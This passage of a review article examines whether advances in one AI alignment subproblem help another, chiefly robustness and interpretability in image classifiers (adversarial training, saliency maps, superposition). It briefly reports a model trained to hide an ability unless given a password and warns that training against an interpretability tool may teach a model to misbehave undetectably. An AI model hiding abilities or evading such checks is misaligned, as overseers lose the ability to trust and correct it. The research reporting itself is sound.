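# Whether progress on one AI alignment problem helps with another: the claimed synergies and their evidence

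## What it means for one alignment problem to help another

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers divide the task into subproblems, such as making a model resist attacks, reading its internal workings or getting it to answer honestly, each with its own methods and benchmarks. People who work on one subproblem often justify the work partly by how it will help with another. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) build this idea into Google DeepMind's research plan by classing interpretability and uncertainty estimation as "enablers", areas that strengthen the other defences. They expect interpretability to prove useful in many places or in none, and they conceded in April 2025 that it had not yet delivered the uses they had in mind. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*,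 Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes the models safer at all, and find it unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Part of the trouble is that "helps" covers several different relations, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

### The subproblems

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended on inputs designed to make it fail, such as an image with slightly altered pixels or a prompt that tricks a chatbot into answering a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers usually improve it through adversarial training, in which they search for such inputs and train the model to behave well on them.

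Barez and colleagues define interpretability as the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by finding out what the model has learned, whereas behavioural testing examines only the outputs.

Oversight means judging a system's outputs well enough to train or correct it. This gets harder as the system's abilities exceed the overseer's. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model try to show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. An alignment audit is a narrower investigation of a single model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

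In reward learning, people judge a model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) on those judgments, then use its scores to train the first. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the method assumes that raters recognise a good answer when they see one and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

Three more subproblems concern whether what a model says matches its internal beliefs and knowledge. A model is honest if it says what it believes and accurate if what it believes is true, so an honest model can still be wrong. Latent knowledge is information that a model has internally but may not report. Eliciting it means either training the model to report it or reading it from the model's internals. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about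 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

### The tools

The same few techniques are used across these areas. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. White-box tools use these internal values, while black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs.

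A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one property. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the example of a linear function ℓ of the activation vector h, which probes for grammatical number if, for some threshold c, ℓ(h) > c predicts that the subject of the sentence is plural. Probes need little compute because the model has already turned the text into a convenient form. But they need labelled examples, and Shah and colleagues rate them as low-confidence evidence because a standard probe establishes a correlation without verifying that the model uses the information the probe finds.

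A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector y as y ≈ Φx, where the columns of the matrix Φ form a dictionary of directions and x is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients:

‖y − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from only a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. The dictionary usually has more directions than y has dimensions, because networks are thought to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). It is unclear whether the autoencoder finds the network's own features or just a convenient set of coordinates. Mathematicians have proved that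 the dictionary can be recovered when the coefficients are exactly sparse and their patterns of use are well spread. But *Math for AI safety* notes that features in real networks occur together, which breaks those conditions.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by modifying the same internals. In the simplest method, a researcher averages the model's activations on texts that express a concept, such as positive sentiment, and subtracts the average on texts that do not. The researcher then adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations on a new prompt.

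Finally, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, so that they can test a method against a known answer. Shah and colleagues describe one case, in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then found that fine-tuning the model on expert demonstrations, without the password, often brought the hidden ability back.

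### Four relations between two advances

A spillover occurs when progress on one subproblem causes a measurable gain on another. In a small example from 2022, Ziegler and colleagues found that highlighting the pieces of text with the most influence on a model's output could cut the time needed to find adversarial examples by 35%. An interpretability tool thus sped up robustness work, although finding failures faster does not by itself make a model fail less.

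Spillovers can also be negative. If developers train a model against an interpretability tool until the tool no longer detects anything bad, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the tool can't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore advise using different techniques for training a model and for checking it afterwards. They argue that using a tool to improve oversight during training can make it less reliable for later audits.

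Complements are two advances that are worth more together than the sum of what each adds alone. The idea comes from economics. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, used it to explain why the practices of Japanese firms worked well as a set and often disappointed companies abroad that copied them one at a time. Write V(a,b) for some result of interest, where a is 1 if advance A is in place and 0 if not, and b does the same for advance B. A and B are complements if

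V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0)

so that A adds more when B is present than when B is absent. If A adds less when B is present, the two are substitutes: each makes the other less needed.

In an invented example, a safety score is 40 with neither advance, 45 with A alone and 60 with B alone. To determine the relation between A and B, we also need the score with both.

| V(1,1) | A adds without B | A adds with B | Relation |
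|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 15 | complements |
| 65 | 5 | 5 | neither: the gains simply add |
| 60 | 5 | 0 | substitutes |

The relation is symmetric. In the top row, B adds 20 points without A and 30 with it, the same difference of 10 as for A. Milgrom and Roberts use a weaker form of the inequality, which the middle row also satisfies; the strict form distinguishes complementarity from plain addition. They also point out that two changes can be harmful separately but beneficial together. If the scores were 40 with neither advance, 38 with A alone, 37 with B alone and 50 with both, an experimenter who tried A and B separately would reject both.

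Two advances can be complements without any spillover between them. For example, a better probe and a better reward model might together make a system much safer even if the probe does nothing to improve the reward model. Showing that two advances are complements requires measuring the system with neither, with each alone, and with both. An experiment that adds one advance to a fixed system covers only two of these four cases.

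In the last relation, common cause, neither problem helps the other. Two safety measures rise together because a third factor raises both. The factor most often suspected is general capability. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025), a paper on helpful, honest and harmless AI, cites a finding that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with it. Economists met the same difficulty in studies of firms. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, showed that unobserved differences between firms can bias the standard tests for complements, and that several different tests can err in similar ways, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

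### Why the relation matters for dividing research effort

Suppose a funder has already paid for B. In the top row of the table, paying for A as well adds 15 points, and in the bottom row it adds nothing. A commenter on *the academic contribution to ai safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied this reasoning to neglected areas of safety. The commenter argued that neglecting an area does little damage if another can substitute for it. For example, debate could substitute for amplification, a method in which a human overseer splits a hard task into easier parts for AI assistants. Where areas are complements, as the commenter took alignment and robustness to be, neglecting one is a problem and researchers probably have to solve both. Another comment in the thread described a case in which progress on one problem does harm, where reward engineering gets much better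 without matching progress on whether models adopt the goals they are trained on.

These are plausible guesses, and nobody in the thread measured anything. Dung and Mai are more systematic, though they too rely on argument and call their analysis exploratory. They start from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the others still work if one fails. Ten independent protections that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, they will all fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques across seven general ways of failing, and conclude that training on human feedback and its closest relatives share almost all their weak points. Debate and representation engineering (reading and editing concepts in a model's activations) have different weak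 points, and a combination would leave only one of the seven ways of failing uncovered, which is dangerous generalisation from alignment training.

Dung and Mai call debate and representation engineering "complementary", but not in the economists' sense. Let V be the probability that at least one protection works. One protection that works nine times in ten gives 0.9, and a second, independent and equally reliable, raises this to 0.99. The second adds 0.09 where the first added 0.9, so by the inequality they are substitutes. The second is still useful, because it cuts the risk of failure tenfold. Substitutes are advances that can each do the same job, whereas complements tend to appear where a job needs both.

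### Four questions for any claimed synergy

To show that one property improves another, researchers have to change the first property, not just observe it vary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with refusal, when a chatbot declines harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, this shows only that refusal is decodable there, because something in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. If researchers replace the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that the activations affect refusal under the conditions they tested. Similarly, a survey of existing models may find that the robust ones are also easier to interpret, but to show that robustness is responsible, researchers have to train the same model with and without the robustness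 method and compare the results.

Even an experiment of this kind can mislead if the training also changed the model's capability. For example, a model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. To control for this, researchers can compare versions of equal general ability or adjust for a capability score, a single number that summarises a model's results on ability tests.

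Whether a method helps also depends on whether a simpler one, given equal effort, would have done as well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared them with probes and steering vectors built from a few examples, and found the simpler methods less interpretable and less effective for steering. But training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute once and yields millions of features, while a probe may need its own dataset for each concept. The comparison therefore depends on whether a researcher wants one concept and has plenty of labelled examples, or does not know what to look for. It also needs a baseline with no meaningful structure to find, because Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automated explanations of features scored well even on random structure.

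Results often do not hold outside the laboratory setup. Joshi and colleagues list directions that predict a behaviour accurately but do not control it reliably, and circuits (groups of connected components inside a model) that seem to govern a behaviour on the test set but prove brittle when the inputs change. Shah and colleagues recount a 2018 example from robustness research, in which several new defences for image classifiers relied on hiding the gradients, the signals that attackers follow to find a damaging input. Within months, Athalye and colleagues had designed better attacks that fully defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh. Any benefit to another subproblem that depended on those defences would have been lost too. Model organisms carry a related risk, since a flaw that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to find or remove than one that arises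 in ordinary training.

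## Image classifiers trained against attacks and their more readable features

The claim that robustness helps interpretability began with a few 2018 and 2019 papers on image classifiers. Researchers trained the same network twice, once in the ordinary way and once against attacks, and compared what the two versions had learned. The networks trained against attacks were easier to interpret, although nobody had trained them for that.

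### Training against the worst case

Adversarial examples, the altered inputs that make a model fail, can differ from the original images by too little for a person to see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against such inputs as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

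Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters. L is the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. S is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may use, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed alteration that raises the loss the most. The developer then chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible, which is the outer minimum. Ordinary training minimizes the loss without the inner maximum.

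For a deep network the inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute in reasonable time, so researchers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
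3. Move every pixel a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection, Π in the formula below.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each round of the attack computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))). Adversarial training runs this attack on the training images, then uses the altered images instead of the originals to update the model's parameters.

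The attack might miss the worst alteration, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that much worse alterations are at least hard to find by following gradients. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

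### Gradients that follow visible edges

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made images from the gradient that attackers use. Such an image is one kind of saliency map, which marks the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive. The images looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. They argued that people don't react to tiny pixel changes either, so a network that has learned to ignore them has more in common with human vision. They called these experiments exploratory.

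The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found it in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019).

A saliency map that looks sensible to a person may not explain the network's decision. For example, an edge detector draws a clean outline of any photograph, regardless of how a classifier labels it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't have been showing what the network learned. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some well-known methods, such as guided backpropagation,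 produced maps that didn't depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found a weakness in the test: its results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on purpose-built tasks with several objects in each picture. This is a defense of guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that a saliency map is accurate because it looks good.

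The objection is weaker against robust networks than against guided backpropagation, because a plain gradient is computed from the parameters and measures exactly how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The noisy gradient of an ordinary network is just as faithful in this narrow sense. The robust network's tidy map is therefore an equally accurate description of a different network whose behaviour is easier to describe, rather than a better explanation of the same network.

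More convincing evidence comes from experiments that alter images. Tsipras and colleagues let the attack change images by far more than the ε used in training. Images altered to fool robust networks began to look like members of another class, while those altered to fool ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals.

### Working backwards from a network's features

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the activations, written R(x), of the layer just before the output. They trained the same architecture (ResNet-50, a widely used image network) with and without attacks, mainly on photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish.

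The first experiment took two unrelated images and altered the first until its activations matched those of the second, by minimising ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖. With the ordinary network this was easy, and the altered image still looked like the first, so two pictures that no person would confuse had nearly identical activations at the layer where the network makes its decision. With the robust network, the altered image resembled the second, even when the second belonged to a class absent from training. Matching the activations closely also required a far larger change than any used in the robust network's training.

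In the second experiment, they altered an image to make one coordinate of R as large as possible. This produced meaningless patterns with ordinary networks but recognisable features, such as stripes, with robust ones. In robust networks, the same coordinate gave the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the unaltered test images that activated the coordinate most. Earlier researchers had obtained attractive pictures from ordinary networks by constraining what the picture could look like, but that makes it hard to separate the network's contribution from the effect of the constraints.

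This is good evidence of a spillover, because the researchers changed the robustness training and kept the architecture and data the same. General capability can't be the common cause, since the robust networks were somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. The outcome measure is weaker, because the researchers judged whether features were "recognisable" mostly by looking at pictures. A stricter test would measure whether people who had seen the pictures could predict the network's mistakes.

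### Robust and non-robust features

Why would an ordinary network have unreadable features in the first place? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that the unreadable patterns are real and help with classification. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

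E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed alteration:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones, or the reverse.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built two datasets from CIFAR-10. For the first, they paired each training image x with another training image chosen at random. They altered the random image until its activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of x, then gave it x's label. Because they chose the starting image without regard to the label, any feature that did not affect this network's activations should have been uninformative about the label on average. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary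 way, without attacks. For the second dataset, which served as a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

| Training method and data | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Ordinary training, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% |
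| Ordinary training, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% |

The most important result is in the third row, where a network trained without attacks still resisted nearly half of them. Its training data mostly lacked the features an attacker could exploit.

The second construction took the opposite approach. The researchers took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. Yet a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. That version used random target classes, and a little information from visible features may have leaked into it. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next, so the visible features consistently indicated the wrong answer, but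 accuracy was still 43.7%. When the researchers used a robust network to make the alterations, accuracy fell to 5.8%.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such patterns are as useful as this suggests. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This objection matters for the theory of adversarial examples but less for interpretability, which is affected as long as ordinary classifiers rely on the patterns.

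If ordinary classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation of one has to include those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that researchers can't get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people without changing how they train the model. This claim is stronger than the observation that robust training makes gradients easier to read, because it implies that better interpretability tools can't solve some interpretability problems. It also limits the benefit of robust training, because studying a robust network may reveal little about the ordinary one already in use.

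### Why the gradient should resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found a case where the link is exact. Take a linear classifier that computes the score Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩, the inner product of the image x with a fixed weight vector z, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. The shortest change that flips the sign runs straight along z, and the gradient of the score is z itself. So:

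distance to the decision boundary: ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖

alignment of image and gradient: α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖ = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ρ(x)

For images of a given length, the more robust the classifier is at an image x, the more its gradient at x must look like x or −x.

This equality fails in a deep network for several reasons. A constant term b changes the distance to |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖ but does not appear in the alignment. With many classes, robustness depends on the gap between the top score and its closest rival, while the usual saliency map shows only the gradient of the top score. In a non-linear network, the gradient also varies with the input, so its direction at x need not be the direction of the nearest boundary.

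Etmann and colleagues measured how closely a network's robustness is related to its alignment, meaning how well its gradient matches the image. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using seven strengths of a penalty on the gradient's size, which makes networks more robust. Median alignment rose with median robustness across the seven networks. Within a single network, though, robustness on an image had no visible correlation with alignment on that image, so a gradient that closely matches a photograph is poor evidence that the network is robust on that photograph. The correlation was strong on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits.

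They also warned against treating alignment as a measure of interpretability. In an image of a digit on a black background, the black pixels have value zero and add nothing to the inner product, so correctly marking the absence of a stroke would not raise a map's score. A worse problem, which Adebayo's edge detector also illustrated, is that a gradient that simply copied the input would get the highest possible score.

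*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an account that does not require the gradient to resemble the input. Photographs fill only a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays. A small change to a photograph has a part that stays on the manifold, giving another plausible photograph, and a part that leaves it, which looks like noise. The paper proves that, for very small random noise, the share of the output's variation that comes from the off-manifold part equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A network that mostly ignores off-manifold noise must therefore have gradients that look like plausible changes to a photograph.

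They then separated the signal in an image, such as the cat, from distractors, such as a background unrelated to the label. They proved that an ideal classifier's gradient lies entirely on the signal. If robust networks come close to this ideal, their gradients point to the parts of the image that matter, as well as looking good, which would partly answer Adebayo's objection.

The claim that adversarial training makes a network insensitive mainly to noise is a hypothesis. The training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is not obvious why the effect should be selective. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss makes it so, because that loss is computed on real images and the network has to stay sensitive to whatever distinguishes them. In their experiments, off-manifold robustness correlated well with how closely a network's gradients matched those of a generative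 model. They also found that weak, well-matched and excessive robustness affect accuracy and gradients differently, so readability need not keep improving as robustness increases.

### Training the gradients directly

If robust networks have readable gradients, training a network to have readable gradients might also make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks on unaltered images with an extra loss term. The term rewarded a small angle between the network's gradient for each class and a target direction that should make the image look more like that class. In the simplest versions, the target pointed from the image towards an example of the class or the class average. In the best version, it came from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

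Ganz and colleagues trained networks to align their gradients with target images, and this made the networks more robust even without training on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 0% of attacked images correctly, while the network with diffusion-based targets classified 55.39% correctly. Etmann and colleagues had pointed out that such experiments could be confounded, because a penalty meant to align the gradient may also shrink it, and shrinking alone brings robustness. The term Ganz and colleagues used depends only on the gradient's direction, so it doesn't reward shrinking. The diffusion model also brings in extra knowledge about images, but using a simple class average as the target still gave 47.25%.

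They also added their term to adversarial training, which gives all four results needed to test whether the two methods are complements. The first row of the table shows results against the type of attack that the adversarial training was designed for, and the second shows results against a different type.

| Type of attack | Neither | Gradient term alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
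| Same as in training | 0.00% | 55.39% | 60.82% | 61.73% |
| Different | 0.00% | 23.97% | 19.63% | 23.52% |

In the first row, the gradient term adds 55 points without adversarial training and less than one point with it, so the two methods are substitutes by the inequality for complements. One would expect this if both push the network towards the same features, and it supports the idea that robustness and readable gradients are closely connected. A developer who already uses one method therefore has less to gain from adding the other, although combining them helped more with a different form of adversarial training.

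Interpretability researchers can no longer treat a gradient's appearance as independent evidence about the network once developers have trained the gradient to look right. Shah and colleagues' advice to keep the tools for training a model separate from the tools for checking it applies here too.

### The cost in accuracy

Making an image classifier robust to attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a normally trained network classified 92.20% of unaltered images correctly, and none under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Training against that attack raised accuracy under attack to 41.93% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.57%. When the attack used in training was limited to 2 levels, accuracy on unaltered images fell only to 89.64%.

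In one constructed example, a classifier must lose accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist attacks. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and an attacker can't flip it. Many other features are each only slightly informative, but averaging them gives over 99% accuracy. An attacker can reverse that average by shifting each feature slightly. Any classifier that is wrong on at most a fraction δ of ordinary inputs is right on at most a fraction 19δ of attacked ones, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% under attack.

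*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic, which would mean that the training methods cause it. Ganz and colleagues' results on a small vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches, fit this view. Adversarial training lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 80.51% to 72.81%, while the gradient term raised it to 85.75% and also gave better protection against attacks. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the term made up for the small amount of training data, so the gain might not carry over to larger datasets.

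### Transformers and language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, and adversarial training may not be the only way to get useful saliency maps from newer ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer and reports that its saliency maps changed greatly under Adebayo's randomisation test, which scrambles the model's weights. This suggests that architecture can also make the maps depend on what the model has learned.

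None of the experiments above involved a language model, and they would not carry over directly. A prompt consists of separate tokens, which cannot be adjusted slightly as pixels can, and its gradient is not a picture that a person can recognise. For language models, the claim has to be about internal features instead. Two papers from 2025 examine internal features in robust image networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes the readability of robust networks to reduced superposition, whereas *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training can increase superposition.

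## Superposition as the explanation for readable robust models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea that adversarial training makes networks readable by reducing superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions. If the idea is right, robustness and interpretability research partly share a problem, because attackers exploit the same overlaps between features that confuse researchers. Experiments on very small networks support the idea, but experiments on larger ones have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure superposition in different ways.

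### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero on most inputs and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed layer h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains one learned constant (a bias) per feature.

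The matrix WᵀW contains the effect of each feature on the reconstruction of every other. The entry for a feature with itself is the squared length of its direction, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The entry for two different features is Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is zero only if their directions are at right angles. At most m directions can all be at right angles to each other in m dimensions, so if a network represents more than m features, some of them must overlap. When a feature is active, it slightly shifts the reconstruction of the features it overlaps with, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

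A purely linear network does best by representing the m most important features and ignoring the rest. A network with a ReLU can do better, because the ReLU removes negative interference when the affected feature is absent, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too. This works as long as few features are active at once, because interference then rarely adds up. For example, when each of five features was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

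### How an attacker adds up small overlaps

An attacker can deliberately make the interference add up. If 100 features share 20 dimensions, and their directions all have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.2, positive or negative.

Suppose that feature 1 is absent and has a bias of −0.3. If one other feature is fully active, it adds about 0.2 to the reconstruction of feature 1 at most. The total is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network correctly reports that feature 1 is absent. Now suppose that an attacker starts from an empty input and changes each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative:

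99 × 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.99 − 0.3 = 0.69

The network's reading of feature 1 is now 0.69, although the attacker never changed that feature. The whole change has a length of about 0.5 (0.05 × √99). Without superposition, the attacker would have to raise feature 1 itself by 0.99 to produce the same increase in the reading.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable. Its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and roughly equals the number of features the network represents.

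Elhage and colleagues then listed what one would expect if superposition were a major cause of adversarial examples in real networks. Robust networks would have less superposition, and they would perform worse because they would represent fewer features. They might also be easier to interpret. The researchers presented this as the argument of a "superposition maximalist" and were reluctant to say how much of it holds in practice. They also briefly trained the toy network against attacks. Superposition fell, but it disappeared only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input.

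Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism in classifiers, where the last layer has a direction for each class that researchers can read from the weights. In small synthetic networks, the attacks that gradient descent found nearly matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between these directions. When they made the layer as wide as the number of classes, so that no directions had to overlap, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

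In vision transformers, the overlaps predicted which classes an attack would disturb besides the true class and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions for ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the transformers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed, presumably because attackers found other weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

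### Evidence that robust training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis used the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to test the link in both directions. They first varied superposition and measured vulnerability. Networks use more superposition when features are rarer, so they trained 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in 10% to 100% of inputs, depending on the network. Vulnerability rose with features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had designed. It also rose under a more standard attack, except for a dip where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

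Gorton and Lewis then made the same networks more robust, by training them on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, and measured their superposition. When features were equally rare, the robust networks represented fewer features per dimension than the originals. They also resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on which features overlap, as well as how many.

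Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could run only the second experiment on these networks. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 image networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and the others against attacks of three sizes. Because they did not know the networks' true features, they used the autoencoders' reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. An autoencoder that can use only a fixed number of entries at a time should reproduce a layer's activations less accurately if the layer packs in more features. The error was lower in the more robust networks.

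Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer directions. Almost any compression method would then reproduce them more accurately. This would not require less superposition, because the same number of features would overlap more in fewer effective dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues saw something like this when they strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the attacks followed the overlaps more closely. Shi and colleagues also object that nobody has tested the alternative explanations for the lower error in ResNet18.

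Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features an image activates. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images altered by a multi-step attack. One would expect this increase if attacks work through interference. However, attacked images might also activate more features because they produce network activations unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

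### Evidence that it can increase superposition

Bereska and colleagues also fitted sparse autoencoders, but they measured how evenly a network uses its features. They added up each feature's activation over many inputs and divided by the total for all features, which gives the feature's share pᵢ. From the shares they calculated an effective number of features F, and divided it by the number of neurons N:

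F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F/N

The sum in the first formula, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If a layer uses four features equally, F is 4. If one feature accounts for 97% of the activation and three others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2, because the three small features add little. A layer with ψ above 1 has more effective features than neurons, so it is in superposition by this definition. In toy networks, where the correct value is known, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with that value.

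Bereska and colleagues then trained many image networks against attacks of different strengths, varying the number of classes, the difficulty of the images and the size of the network. F fell in some settings, as Elhage and colleagues' prediction implies, but rose in others.

| Setting | Largest change in effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Tasks with two classes | twice as many |
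| Tasks with ten classes | 60% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues explain this by how much capacity a network has for its task. In the "abundance" regime, where the task is easy or the network is large, training against attacks adds features that help with defence. In the "scarcity" regime, where the task is hard or the network is small, the same training removes features. The narrowest single-layer networks lost features whatever the number of classes, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. When they cut ResNet-18 to a quarter of its normal width, the deep layers no longer gained features.

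The two regimes do not explain all the results. With three classes, weak attacks in training increased the number of features and stronger ones reduced it. Some networks also had fewer features on two-class tasks than on three-class ones. The statistical analysis also pooled counts from ordinary and attacked images. If attacked images activate more features, as Gorton and Lewis found, some of the apparent growth could come from the images rather than the training.

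### Whether the results conflict

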